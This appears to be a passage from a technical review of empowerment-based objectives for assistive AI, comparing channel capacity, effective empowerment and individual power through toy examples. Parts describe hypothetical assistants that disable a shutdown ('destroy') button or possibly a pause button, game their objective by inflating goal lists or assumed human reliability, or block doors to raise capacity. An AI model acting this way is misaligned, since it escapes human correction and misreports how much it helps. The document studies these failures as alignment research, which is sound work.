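| Right 48% of the time (β = 1) | 1.83 | 2 | 0.17 |
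| At random (β = 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The averaged score is 2 bits in every row. It no longer penalizes a decisive person, but it is the same for someone who always gets the right door and someone who presses at random. Its meaning has also changed, because the decisive person has the same control as when the score was 0, and all 2 bits come from the observer's ignorance of what that person wants that day.

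The average is also hard to maintain over a long interaction. When Myers and colleagues link effective empowerment to a person's expected reward, they condition on the history so far. If the first few actions reveal the goal, a decisive person's remaining actions are predictable from that history, and their score drops back toward 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cap the total information a decisive person with N equally likely goals can generate at log₂ N bits, however long the interaction lasts.

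### The range of possible futures

Myers and colleagues also describe mutual information geometrically. Each action leads to its own distribution over later states, and mutual information is the size of the set of distributions that the person can reach. They equate it with the largest divergence between a single action's distribution and the average distribution. If D(a) is the divergence for action a, as in the calculation of capacity, they claim that I = max D(a).

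This is true only for the action frequencies that achieve channel capacity. Mutual information is the average of the divergences D(a), and every action in use has the largest divergence only at those frequencies. For all other behavior, the mutual information is smaller than the largest divergence.

The panel with two reliable buttons and one random button is a simple counterexample. If the person presses all three equally often, the divergences are 1, 1 and 0 bits, so the mutual information is their average, 0.67 bits, while the largest divergence is 1 bit. The gap can be much wider on the four-button panel. If the person always presses button 1, the mutual information is 0, but the divergence for each of the other buttons is infinite, because pressing it would open a door that never opens when the person presses only button 1.

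Ji and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, show that capacity equals the radius of the set of reachable distributions. They also show that all of an agent's skills lie at that distance from the center, provided that the agent has optimized both the skills and how often it uses each one.

The correction weakens the intuitive case for effective empowerment. Because the identity does not hold for all behavior, a higher score does not always mean that the person can reach a wider range of futures. The score can also rise when only the person's habits change, as when the person with the 90/10 habit starts pressing both buttons equally often.

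### When the calculation uses random actions instead

A later experiment defines the score under actual behavior but computes it using random moves. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to raise one user's effective empowerment on a small grid and measured what happened to a bystander. They define effective empowerment using the policies that the user, the bystander and the assistant follow. Their algorithm instead tries each of an agent's possible first actions equally often while everyone else moves at random, then has everyone move at random until the third step. The simulated people in the experiment actually take the shortest path to their goals.

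The substitution is understandable because the state in their model includes the goals. Somebody who follows a fixed shortest path to a known goal would therefore score at or near 0 almost everywhere, and the assistant would have little to learn from. Random actions avoid this problem, but the result is closer to Du and colleagues' shortcut than to a measure of what the person does.

The choice of behavior model seems to have affected how the assistants treated the bystander. Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's score was lower than it would have been with an assistant acting at random. In one set of 100 layouts, the assistant could move any block and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of these layouts, compared with 27% for the one that maximized the user's score. Yang and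 colleagues suggest that freezing the bystander brings little benefit because the user's score is already calculated as if the bystander moves at random. They did not test this explanation by changing the assumed behavior.

### A code assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues use effective empowerment to decide how much code an assistant should write before handing control back to the programmer. The state is the program so far, and the programmer's action is the next token, a word or fragment of code. They don't have the programmer's policy, so they substitute a language model's predictions of the next token.

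To create a training example, their method cuts an existing program at a random point. A language model then reads the code after the cut and computes the probability of the whole stretch as it grows. The method keeps the longest stretch that satisfies

−log₂ P(stretch | program so far) < η,

where η is a threshold that the designer sets. With η = 0.32, the probability has to stay above about 80%. If the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46, so the method keeps three tokens. Ellis and colleagues fine-tune the assistant to write such stretches and nothing more.

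Unpredictability is linked to effective empowerment because, as described above, an action's influence can't exceed its unpredictability. Code that anyone could have predicted gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant can write it. But unpredictability doesn't guarantee influence. A programmer's choice of variable name can be very hard to predict and have no effect on what the program does, so the assistant may stop at choices that don't matter. The estimate of unpredictability is also noisy because it uses only the one continuation that appears in the data. For a choice with 90/10 odds, it gives either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, while the true entropy is 0.47 bits.

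A programmer who knows exactly what to write next does not score 0, because the language model isn't given their plan. Ellis and colleagues deliberately withheld the problem statement from it. The measured uncertainty therefore includes uncertainty about the goal, as in the average over four doors, so the stopping point depends on how well the model predicts. If it could infer the programmer's whole plan from the first few lines, every token would be predictable, and the rule would let the assistant write the entire program.

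A language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, not people, wrote the training programs, which were solutions to 4,138 competition problems. The same model simulated the programmer in the main experiment. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the programmer. The table shows the share of 554 problems solved, next to the best result from any assistant that used the same underlying model without the stopping rule.

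| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With the stopping rule | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The stopping rule did better in all six comparisons, though its lead of two percentage points in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, which is larger than any single improvement in the paper's results tables. None of the comparisons includes a simulated programmer working alone, so some of the advantage may come from interfering less rather than helping more.

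In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in an order that neither they nor the researchers knew. One assistant used the stopping rule, and the other was the same model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | With the stopping rule | 20-token limit |
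| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 78% would rather use the assistant with the stopping rule, and 17 said they had to delete its work less often. Sixty-one percent ranked it higher on relevance, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

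The figures fit the idea that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but they are weaker evidence about effective empowerment. At these rates, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the assistant with the stopping rule and 21 from the other. The suggestions from the assistant with the stopping rule were about half as long, so fewer deleted characters per suggestion doesn't mean that people kept a larger share of the text. The threshold in this study was 4 instead of 0.32, because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. At that setting, a stretch of code needs only a 1 in 16 chance of being what the programmer would have written, so the assistant could learn to write through three fifty-fifty decisions in a row. A comparison with an assistant trained to give equally short suggestions, cut off at arbitrary points, would show whether people liked that the assistant stopped at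 decisions.

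## The ability to attain each possible goal under a model of behavior

Neither channel capacity nor effective empowerment measures whether people get what they want. On the four-button panel, both can be 2 bits whether a person always opens the right door or presses at random. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a measure that includes possible goals but doesn't require knowing which one the person holds. For each goal on a list, the assistant calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it as a behavior model predicts, then combines the results into a single score. In a 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms and call the score individual power. They took the idea from the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which evaluates people's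 welfare by what they are able to do.

### From attainable goals to bits

A goal *g* is the set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The goal "door 2 is open" includes every state in which door 2 is open, whatever else is true. Some goals, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, depend on the order of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these fit the definition only if each state also records what happened before it.

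The person's capability for a goal, V(s, g), follows from three rules:

- V(s, g) = 1 if state *s* already satisfies the goal.
- V(s, g) = 0 if the interaction has ended without satisfying it.
- V(s, g) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, g) V(s′, g) in every other state.

Here P(s′ | s, g) is the probability of the next state when the person follows the goal-conditioned policy π_H(a | s, g) and the assistant follows its own policy. Capability is the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 so that goals that take longer to reach count for less.

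Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the person presses the right button 87% of the time. If they get only one press, their capability for each door is 0.99 × 0.87, or about 0.86. If they can close a wrong door and try again, their capability V satisfies V = 0.99 × (0.87 + 0.13 V), which gives about 0.99, nearly the same as if they never pressed the wrong button.

Individual power adds up the capabilities, after raising each to a power ζ (zeta) greater than 1:

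W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ.

A person who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits. The table shows the formula's results for the panel, with one goal per door, ζ = 2 and no discount.

| How the person presses buttons | Chance of opening the wanted door | Individual power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the right one | 100% | 2 bits |
| β = 3 | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| β = 1 | 48% | −0.15 bits |
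| At random (β = 0) | 25% | −2 bits |

Zero bits corresponds to a single goal that the person is certain to attain. A negative score means the person has less control than that. The 2026 paper normally rules out negative scores by requiring that every state satisfy at least one possible goal, but its one-step examples drop this requirement, as the table does.

The score handles several cases that were a problem for the other measures. If a broken circuit makes every button open a random door, everyone scores −2 bits. Repairing the circuit raises the decisive person's score to 2 bits but doesn't change the random presser's. If faded labels lead someone to mix up buttons 2 and 3, they can attain only two of the four goals and score 1 bit, so new labels would add another bit. For the door with the six-digit code, the goals are "open" and "shut". A person who doesn't know the code scores almost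 exactly 0 bits, and telling them the code raises their score to 1 bit, however often they then choose to open the door.

The last two results require a behavior model that includes the person's confusion or ignorance. If the model assumes that the person knows which button is which, the score is 2 bits whether or not the labels are readable, so the assistant has no reason to replace unreadable ones.

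Reward inference uses the same kind of model in reverse, to infer goals from actions. When there are several people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores in a way that gives the most weight to those with the least power.

### The exponent

The exponent ζ sets how strongly the score favors reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. The sum for the first person is 1 + 1 = 2. The second person has four possible outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. At ζ = 1, the two people would be equally powerful. At ζ = 2, the first person has 1 bit of power and the second has 0.

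The 2026 paper makes this preference an axiom, so shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. Other axioms require that unreachable goals add nothing, that delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher, and that scores add up across independent situations. Only a formula with the logarithm, the sum and an exponent above 1 satisfies all of these axioms. The axioms for capability are less restrictive, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simple discounted probability for pragmatic reasons.

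Not everyone would accept the consequences of the reliability axiom. Suppose the assistant has time for one repair. It can make door 1 open every time instead of 90% of the time, or it can make door 2, which never opens, open 30% of the time. At ζ = 2, the first repair adds 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to the sum and the second adds 0.09. The assistant would therefore repair door 1, even though someone who needed to get through door 2 would gain much more from the other repair. At ζ = 1, it would repair door 2.

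Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetric. With *k* possible outcomes, full control scores log₂ *k* and a fixed outcome scores 0. If the outcome is completely random whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ = 2. This symmetry is a convenient convention, not evidence of how much people value reliability.

### How the 2025 model predicts behavior

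The 2025 paper supplies its own goal-conditioned policy. With probability ν, the person acts out of habit, following a default policy π₀. Otherwise they make a Boltzmann-rational choice:

π_H(a | s, g) = ν π₀(a | s, g) + (1 − ν) exp(β Q(s, g, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, g, a′)).

Including habits lets the model represent systematic errors. Suppose the person on the panel presses button 1 out of habit 20% of the time and otherwise chooses with β = 3. Their chance of getting door 1 when they want it rises to about 90%, but their chance of getting any other door they want falls to 70%. Their individual power drops from 1.60 to 1.17 bits.

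Unusually, the person in this model calculates the values Q(s, g, a) by assuming that the assistant will respond with the action that is worst for their goal, among those it has not ruled out by a binding commitment. The assistant uses these pessimistic values only to predict what the person will do. It then calculates the person's chance of success using its own actual policy.

Suppose someone wants a parcel from a high shelf. They can ask the assistant for it or climb on a stool, which works 30% of the time. The assistant would always fetch the parcel if asked but hasn't promised to. In the model, the person values asking at 0 and the stool at 0.3, so if they reliably pick the better action, they use the stool and have a capability of 0.3. If the assistant promises to fetch the parcel on request, the person asks and their capability rises to 1. If the model instead had the person average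 over the assistant's two possible responses, asking would be worth 0.5. They would then ask without a promise, so the promise would not increase their capability.

Heitzig and Potham include the worst-case assumption because it gives the assistant a reason to make commitments, and they say it is "not for realism". This is a legitimate way to design an objective, but it changes what the score measures. A person who has asked for parcels fifty times and always received them will ask again, whatever the model predicts, so the score describes someone more suspicious than the actual person.

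In the parcel example, this error may lead only to an unnecessary promise. But if the assistant has no way to make a binding promise, it will treat its own willingness to help as worthless and may put its effort into a better stool. Correcting the model with data is not straightforward, because a model that accurately predicted the person's trust would remove some of the incentive the assumption was meant to create.

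The 2026 paper drops the worst-case belief. It takes the person's goal-conditioned policy as an external input and offers the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice only as an example. The earlier motive is still visible, since Heitzig and Potham say the example "focuses on giving r the right incentives", where *r* is the robot. They add that β could vary with the state, which would give the assistant a reason to seek states where people choose more reliably.

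### How many options to offer

Suppose the assistant decides how many options to put on a menu. Each option satisfies a different goal, and a Boltzmann-rational person values the right option at 1 and the others at 0. With *k* options, the person picks the right one with probability

V = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

All *k* goals have the same capability, so individual power is

W = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

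A longer menu raises the first term because it makes more goals possible. It also makes the last subtraction larger because there are more wrong options to pick by mistake. To find the best length, treat *k* as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero:

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1).

Multiplying out gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

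| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Channel capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

An assistant that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options, because it calculates capacity for an ideal user who never picks the wrong one. Effective empowerment averaged over the goals would also grow as log₂ *k* in this example, because every option remains equally likely. Only individual power falls when the menu becomes too long for the person to use.

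At the supposedly ideal length, the person picks the wrong option almost half the time, although Heitzig and Potham describe the result as avoiding menus that overwhelm people. Substituting the best *k* into the formula for V gives a success rate only slightly above 1 − 1/ζ for any fairly reliable person, so with ζ = 2 such a person always succeeds about half the time on the best menu. With β = 3 and ζ = 3, the best menu has 10 options and the success rate is 69%. The long menu can still be better if the person's goal is missing from the short one, but if the goal is among the first four options, the other 15 only make the person more likely to miss it.

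The best menu length is also very sensitive to β, rising from 2 options at β = 1 to 147 at β = 5. If the assistant assumes β = 5 for a person whose true value is 3, it offers 147 options and predicts a 50% success rate, but the person succeeds only 12% of the time. The Boltzmann formula is also crude for this purpose. It makes every added option equally likely to be chosen by mistake, however different it looks from what the person wants, and it doesn't account for headings or a search box.

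### Asking for confirmation

The same allowance for mistakes can lead an assistant to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person wants the assistant to do either task A or task B, and each message they send is wrong with probability ε. The assistant acts only after receiving an order and *k* − 1 confirmations. Each message takes one time step. If the person fails to confirm, the exchange starts again.

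All *k* messages are right with probability p = (1 − ε)^k, and all are wrong with probability ε^k. With the remaining probability, q = 1 − p − ε^k, the messages disagree and the exchange restarts. The capability for the wanted task therefore satisfies V = γ^k (p + qV), or

V = γ^k p / (1 − γ^k q).

This is the 2026 formula. The 2025 formula leaves out γ^k in the numerator, so it doesn't discount the time taken by the final, successful round. This omission changes the answer for the settings both papers use, a 10% error rate and γ = 0.99.

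| Requests for confirmation | Chance of ending with the right task | Capability, 2026 formula | Capability, 2025 formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The assistant asks twice under the 2025 formula and once under the 2026 formula. The 2026 formula is more consistent, because capability should fall with every step of delay. Under both formulas, the largest gain comes from asking once, and asking a second time makes little difference.

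The number of requests for confirmation first rises with the person's error rate, then falls. With γ = 0.99, the 2026 formula gives no requests at a 1% error rate, one at 10% and two at 20%. The number falls again near 50%, because a very unreliable person often fails to confirm an order that was correct. Raising γ to 0.9999, which represents greater patience, increases the number at a 10% error rate from one to three. The assistant always obeys eventually, since otherwise the person could attain neither goal.

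Heitzig and Potham expect a capacity maximizer to have no incentive to ask for confirmation. Capacity is 1 bit with or without confirmation, because the ideal user never sends the wrong message, and any discount for delay would favor obeying at once. But if the designer defines the channel's input as the order the person meant to give, slips become noise in the channel, and a single order carries only 0.53 bits. One request for confirmation raises that to 0.91 bits, so a capacity maximizer would have an incentive to ask. It would, however, need an estimate of how often people slip, which the usual definition of capacity doesn't require.

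The calculation also assumes that the assistant counts only the person's present power. If the assistant also counts later power, it has another reason to delay an irreversible task, because the person can change their mind until the task is done. A capacity maximizer with a long horizon would have the same reason to delay, much as the copilot in Du and colleagues' experiment kept the lander hovering.

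### Making commitments

Confirmation protects people from their own mistakes, but they also need to know how the assistant will respond to their actions. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person wants either task A or task B done and has two unlabeled buttons. The assistant can perform a task immediately, commit to what each button will do, or leave the buttons unlabeled and respond to presses according to a private plan.

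If the assistant performs task A without waiting, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so the person's score is 0 bits. If it keeps its plan private, the person can only guess which button to press, so each goal has a capability of 1/2. With ζ = 2, the score is then log₂(2 × 1/4), or −1 bit. If it labels the buttons, a person with β = 3 presses the right one 95% of the time, and the score is 0.86 bits. The assistant labels the buttons because that gives the highest score, even though it doesn't know which task the person wants.

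Heitzig and Potham show that this result holds even without worst-case beliefs, since a person who averages over the assistant's possible responses also sees two equally good buttons and guesses. But the person must be reasonably reliable. At ζ = 2, if they press the right button less than 71% of the time (β below about 0.88), the assistant scores higher by picking a task itself and doing it immediately than by labeling the buttons.

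The 2026 paper proves a more general result about an assistant that can bind itself to any fixed plan. If the assistant is helping one perfectly rational person, and none of that person's possible goals concern the commitment itself, then it does at least as well by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. The assistant acts the same either way, but the commitment tells the person what to expect, so they can choose better actions. In most cases this strictly increases their chances of reaching their goal.

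Channel capacity ignores what the person believes, so Heitzig and Potham expect that a capacity maximizer would gain nothing by committing. This is a strong criticism because an assistant is of little use if nobody understands its controls.

The general result requires the person to understand and believe the commitment, but a capable assistant's full plan could be far too complicated to explain. Heitzig and Potham suggest offering a limited number of buttons, each labeled with a different plan. The assistant would start with one randomly chosen goal per button and find the best plan for each. It would then assign every possible goal to the button that served it best, improve each plan for its new group of goals, and repeat. This would produce a small set of commands that covers the list of goals as well as possible.

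### The evidence so far

Most of these results are calculations for toy problems. The 2025 paper also trains an assistant in a small grid, where a locked door separates a person from their goal. The assistant treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The experiment shows that an algorithm can learn useful behavior from this score. It doesn't show that the score is better than channel capacity, because opening a door lets the person reach more places, which also raises channel capacity. The assistant learned by storing a table of values for individual states, which is practical only in very small environments. Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation and empirical tests to a planned companion paper, and say that an assessment with real people in large, safety-critical environments is crucially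 needed.

The behavior model also affects whether people can turn the assistant off. In another calculation in the 2026 paper, the assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys the assistant. Each working button gives the person more options, but the person loses the assistant's help when they use one. For most settings, the assistant keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In one case, where the assistant's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it allows pausing only if it expects the person to press pause less than about one time in eleven. An assistant that overestimated how often people would pause it could therefore disable a pause button that it would have kept under the same objective with a correct forecast.

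### The list of possible goals

An assistant that never guesses the person's actual goal still needs a list of possible goals, and how the designer divides that list affects the score. Suppose the assistant can unlock either a library or a kitchen. The list has 50 library goals, one for each book, and two kitchen goals, cooking and washing up. If the person could attain every goal in whichever room is open, the library scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and the kitchen scores 1 bit. The assistant therefore opens the library, even for someone who is hungry, because the designer listed each book separately, not because anyone decided that reading mattered more than eating.

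Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such choices can distort the measure and leave it open to manipulation. They suggest instead making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the same problem then arises in deciding what the states record. If they include the position of every cushion in the library, moving cushions becomes a large source of power, and the score again rewards control over things the person doesn't care about.

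The risk is greater if the assistant helps to build the list or the behavior model. It could raise its score without helping the person, by splitting easy goals into many versions or by assuming that people are more reliable than they are. On the four-button panel, changing the assumed β from 3 to 5 raises individual power from 1.60 to 1.94 bits, even though the person makes the same mistakes as before. Heitzig and Potham call this kind of error "wishful thinking" and ask for independent attempts to break the approach. Their assistant also favors high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, which limits how strongly it optimizes a flawed measure but doesn't correct the flaw. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, also warn that an assistant maximizing this objective can game the choice of goals, and they announce a companion manuscript on the problem and a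 possible fix.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the assistant begins with no view about the person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those the person's behavior supports. With a hungry person, it would soon learn to open the kitchen. But it would then be inferring goals from behavior, so a person who kept pressing the wrong button because of a faded label could mislead it again.

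## How the measures bound one another and where they come apart

Channel capacity, influence under actual behavior and individual power often give different numbers for the same situation, but they are not independent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four related quantities always come in the same order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence generated by actual behavior ≤ channel capacity.

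All four measures are in bits and cover a fixed number of steps, such as one press of a button or three moves through a building. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory (the sequence of states that follows). The lower bound is calculated from individual power, a score that adds up how well the person could attain each possible goal.

The order means that if a person can reliably attain their goals, they must have influence and their surroundings must have capacity. The reverse does not hold, because each quantity can be large while the one to its left is zero.

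### Directed information

Ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish a person's effect on the world from the world's effect on the person. Suppose that rain each day is a fair coin toss, and that someone carries an umbrella whenever it rained the day before. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, but over ten days the umbrella and rain records share 9 bits of mutual information, because each umbrella decision after the first copies the previous day's recorded weather.

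Directed information separates the two directions. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s and the present definition to James Massey in 1990. For a person's actions A₁, A₂, … and the resulting states S₁, S₂, …, it is

I(A → ξ) = Σ_t I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}),

where ξ (xi) is the trajectory. Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next state, for an observer who already knows every earlier state. In the umbrella example every term is 0. The flow in the other direction, from rain to umbrellas, is 9 bits. The two flows always add up to the ordinary mutual information, so directed information can never exceed it.

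*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses the flow of information from the world to the agent to measure how much an agent's observations shape its actions. It credits Capdepuy's 2011 thesis with redefining empowerment as the largest directed information an agent could generate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use this kind of capacity. This capacity allows for people who react to events and counts the whole trajectory instead of only the last state, so it is never smaller than Klyubin and colleagues' original version.

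The chain of inequalities would fail if its third term were ordinary mutual information. Using an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the capacity from umbrellas to rain is 0, but the mutual information between them is 9 bits.

### Why each inequality holds

Capacity is the maximum influence over all possible behaviors, including the person's own, so influence under actual behavior can't exceed it. For this to hold over several steps, the maximum must include behaviors in which each action depends on past ones. Behavior averaged over goals can have this dependence even if the person, given a goal, chooses each action without regard to earlier ones. For example, to an observer who doesn't know the goal, a person who has just pressed button 2 is more likely to press it again.

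Goal revelation can't exceed that influence because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The bound requires an assistant that doesn't know the goal, and the proof assumes that the assistant's policy depends only on the current state. If someone had told the assistant which of four doors the person wanted, it could open that door while the person did nothing. The open door would reveal 2 bits about the goal, although the person had no influence.

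This step doesn't follow in general from the data processing inequality, the basic theorem of information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The inequality applies here only if an observer who already knows the actions can learn nothing more about the goal from the trajectory. That condition can fail when people react to what they see. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the world is pure noise and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matched their goal. An observer who has the report can then learn about the goal from the state. Their proof instead relies on a theorem by Massey about communication with feedback, which uses directed information.

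The floor comes from an imaginary observer who watches the trajectory and guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If the person succeeds 90% of the time, the guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, another standard theorem, converts an error rate into a limit on the uncertainty that can remain. With N goals and an error rate *e*, the limit is

h(e) + e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e*. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other goals is correct when it is. Goal revelation must be at least log₂ N minus this limit.

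Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the error rate *e* from individual power W, as *e* = 1 − 2^W / N. When the exponent ζ is above 1, this formula overstates the error rate, so the floor is lower but still valid. If *e* is no better than the error rate of blind guessing, the floor is 0. If the person can reach every goal with certainty, *e* is 0 and the floor is log₂ N, the most that any trajectory could reveal.

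This step needs more assumptions than the others. The goals must be equally likely, no trajectory can satisfy more than one of them, and no goal can already be satisfied at the start. In many environments a person could reach several goals one after another, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first one reached. Passing through another goal on the way to the intended one then counts as a failure, which lowers the floor.

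The floor rises with individual power, but individual power has no fixed place in the chain. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as channel capacity for a fully rational person making a single choice, with ζ = 1 and one goal per outcome. For example, suppose a panel's first button always opens door 1 and its second opens each door half the time. A person who presses the button for the door they want has capabilities of 1 and 0.5, so their individual power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, while the capacity is only 0.32 bits. The chain still holds, because the floor is 0.19 bits and revelation and influence are both 0.31 bits.

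### Two bits from knowledge, two bits from confusion

The split of a person's influence into goal revelation and influence that the goal doesn't explain holds for directed information too, however many steps the interaction takes:

I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G).

On the four-button panel with four equally likely goals, an informed person who always presses the right button and a confused person who presses at random each have 2 bits of influence, which equals the capacity. The informed person's influence splits into 2 bits that depend on the goal and 0 bits of randomness, while the confused person's split is 0 + 2.

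However, a high share of goal revelation doesn't guarantee success. The table adds three people with other habits. Each has a total influence of 2 bits, and the floor uses ζ = 2.

| How the person presses buttons | Chance of the right door | Floor | Goal revelation | Influence the goal doesn't explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the right one | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Right 87% of the time (β = 3) | 87% | 0.81 bits | 1.24 bits | 0.76 bits |
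| Mixes up buttons 2 and 3 | 50% | 0.21 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Always one button too far along | 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| At random | 25% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The person who always presses one button too far along never opens the right door, but an observer who knows about the habit can still work out which door they wanted. Of the three measures in bits, only the floor has a different value for this person than for the informed person.

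In this example, total influence equals effective empowerment for a single press. Over several steps the two differ, because *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines effective empowerment by pairing each action with one later state at a random time and taking a discounted sum. The chain therefore doesn't directly bound effective empowerment in longer interactions.

### A board of useless switches

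Capacity can far exceed what a person needs to pursue their goals. If someone wants to go through one of four doors, their actions can reveal at most 2 bits about which door they want, however many other actions are available. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say explicitly that unused capacity is not a fault in the person's behavior. But an assistant that maximizes capacity has an incentive to add capacity the person won't use.

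In their example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it and wants to enter one of them. A nearby board has seven on-off switches that affect nothing else. In each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The assistant can either make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and block the doors.

With the switches working, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step: seven flips or no change. Over three steps, that gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors working, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub throughout, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

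| | Switches work | Doors work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel capacity | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Floor from individual power | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0% | 100% |

An assistant that maximized capacity would block every door. The gap grows without limit as the board gets bigger or the interaction gets longer, and a few switches are enough to reverse the choice. With three steps, it takes only two switches, which give 27 trajectories compared with 13.

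The result also holds if only the final state counts, as in the original definition of empowerment, rather than the whole trajectory. The person can leave the seven switches in 64 different settings but can end up in only five places. The capacities are then 6 bits and 2.32 bits, so the assistant still chooses the switches.

The person could use the switches to signal which room they want. That would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits, and this assistant wouldn't respond to the signal.

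The example is artificial, but it disproves the general claim that increasing a person's capacity preserves their ability to achieve their goals. The example depends on a list of goals that leaves out the switches. If the designer listed every final setting of the board as a separate goal, individual power would favor the switches too.

### An interface with the wires crossed

Goal revelation can also stay high when people can't get what they want. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two outcomes and has a button for each. A working interface delivers the chosen outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same whichever button the person pressed. An observer learns the goal with certainty 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so revelation is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 bits.

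Now cross the wires, so that each button produces the other button's outcome. The person presses the same buttons as before and gets the wrong outcome 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the wiring learns as much as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate has fallen from 90% to zero. The floor drops from 0.531 bits to 0. (With the working interface the floor is below 0.9 bits because it treats each failure as a wrong guess, although the observer can recognize a failure.)

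An assistant that maximized goal revelation would therefore have no reason to uncross the wires. Neither would one that maximized capacity, because capacity also depends only on how distinguishable the outcomes are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no function of goal revelation can guarantee any level of success. They note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out a one-step version of the problem in 2022, in which the keys are randomly rearranged.

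The comparison assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons. With only two buttons and visible results, most people would notice the mistake, switch, and then succeed 90% of the time again. The problem is more serious when there are many controls, the results are slow to appear, or the person gets only one attempt.

### Estimating a floor from records

The lower bound based on individual power depends on how a person would act under goals they may not have, and records of their behavior don't contain that information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower bound that the operator of a deployed system could estimate from logs. This second bound also allows one trajectory to satisfy several goals.

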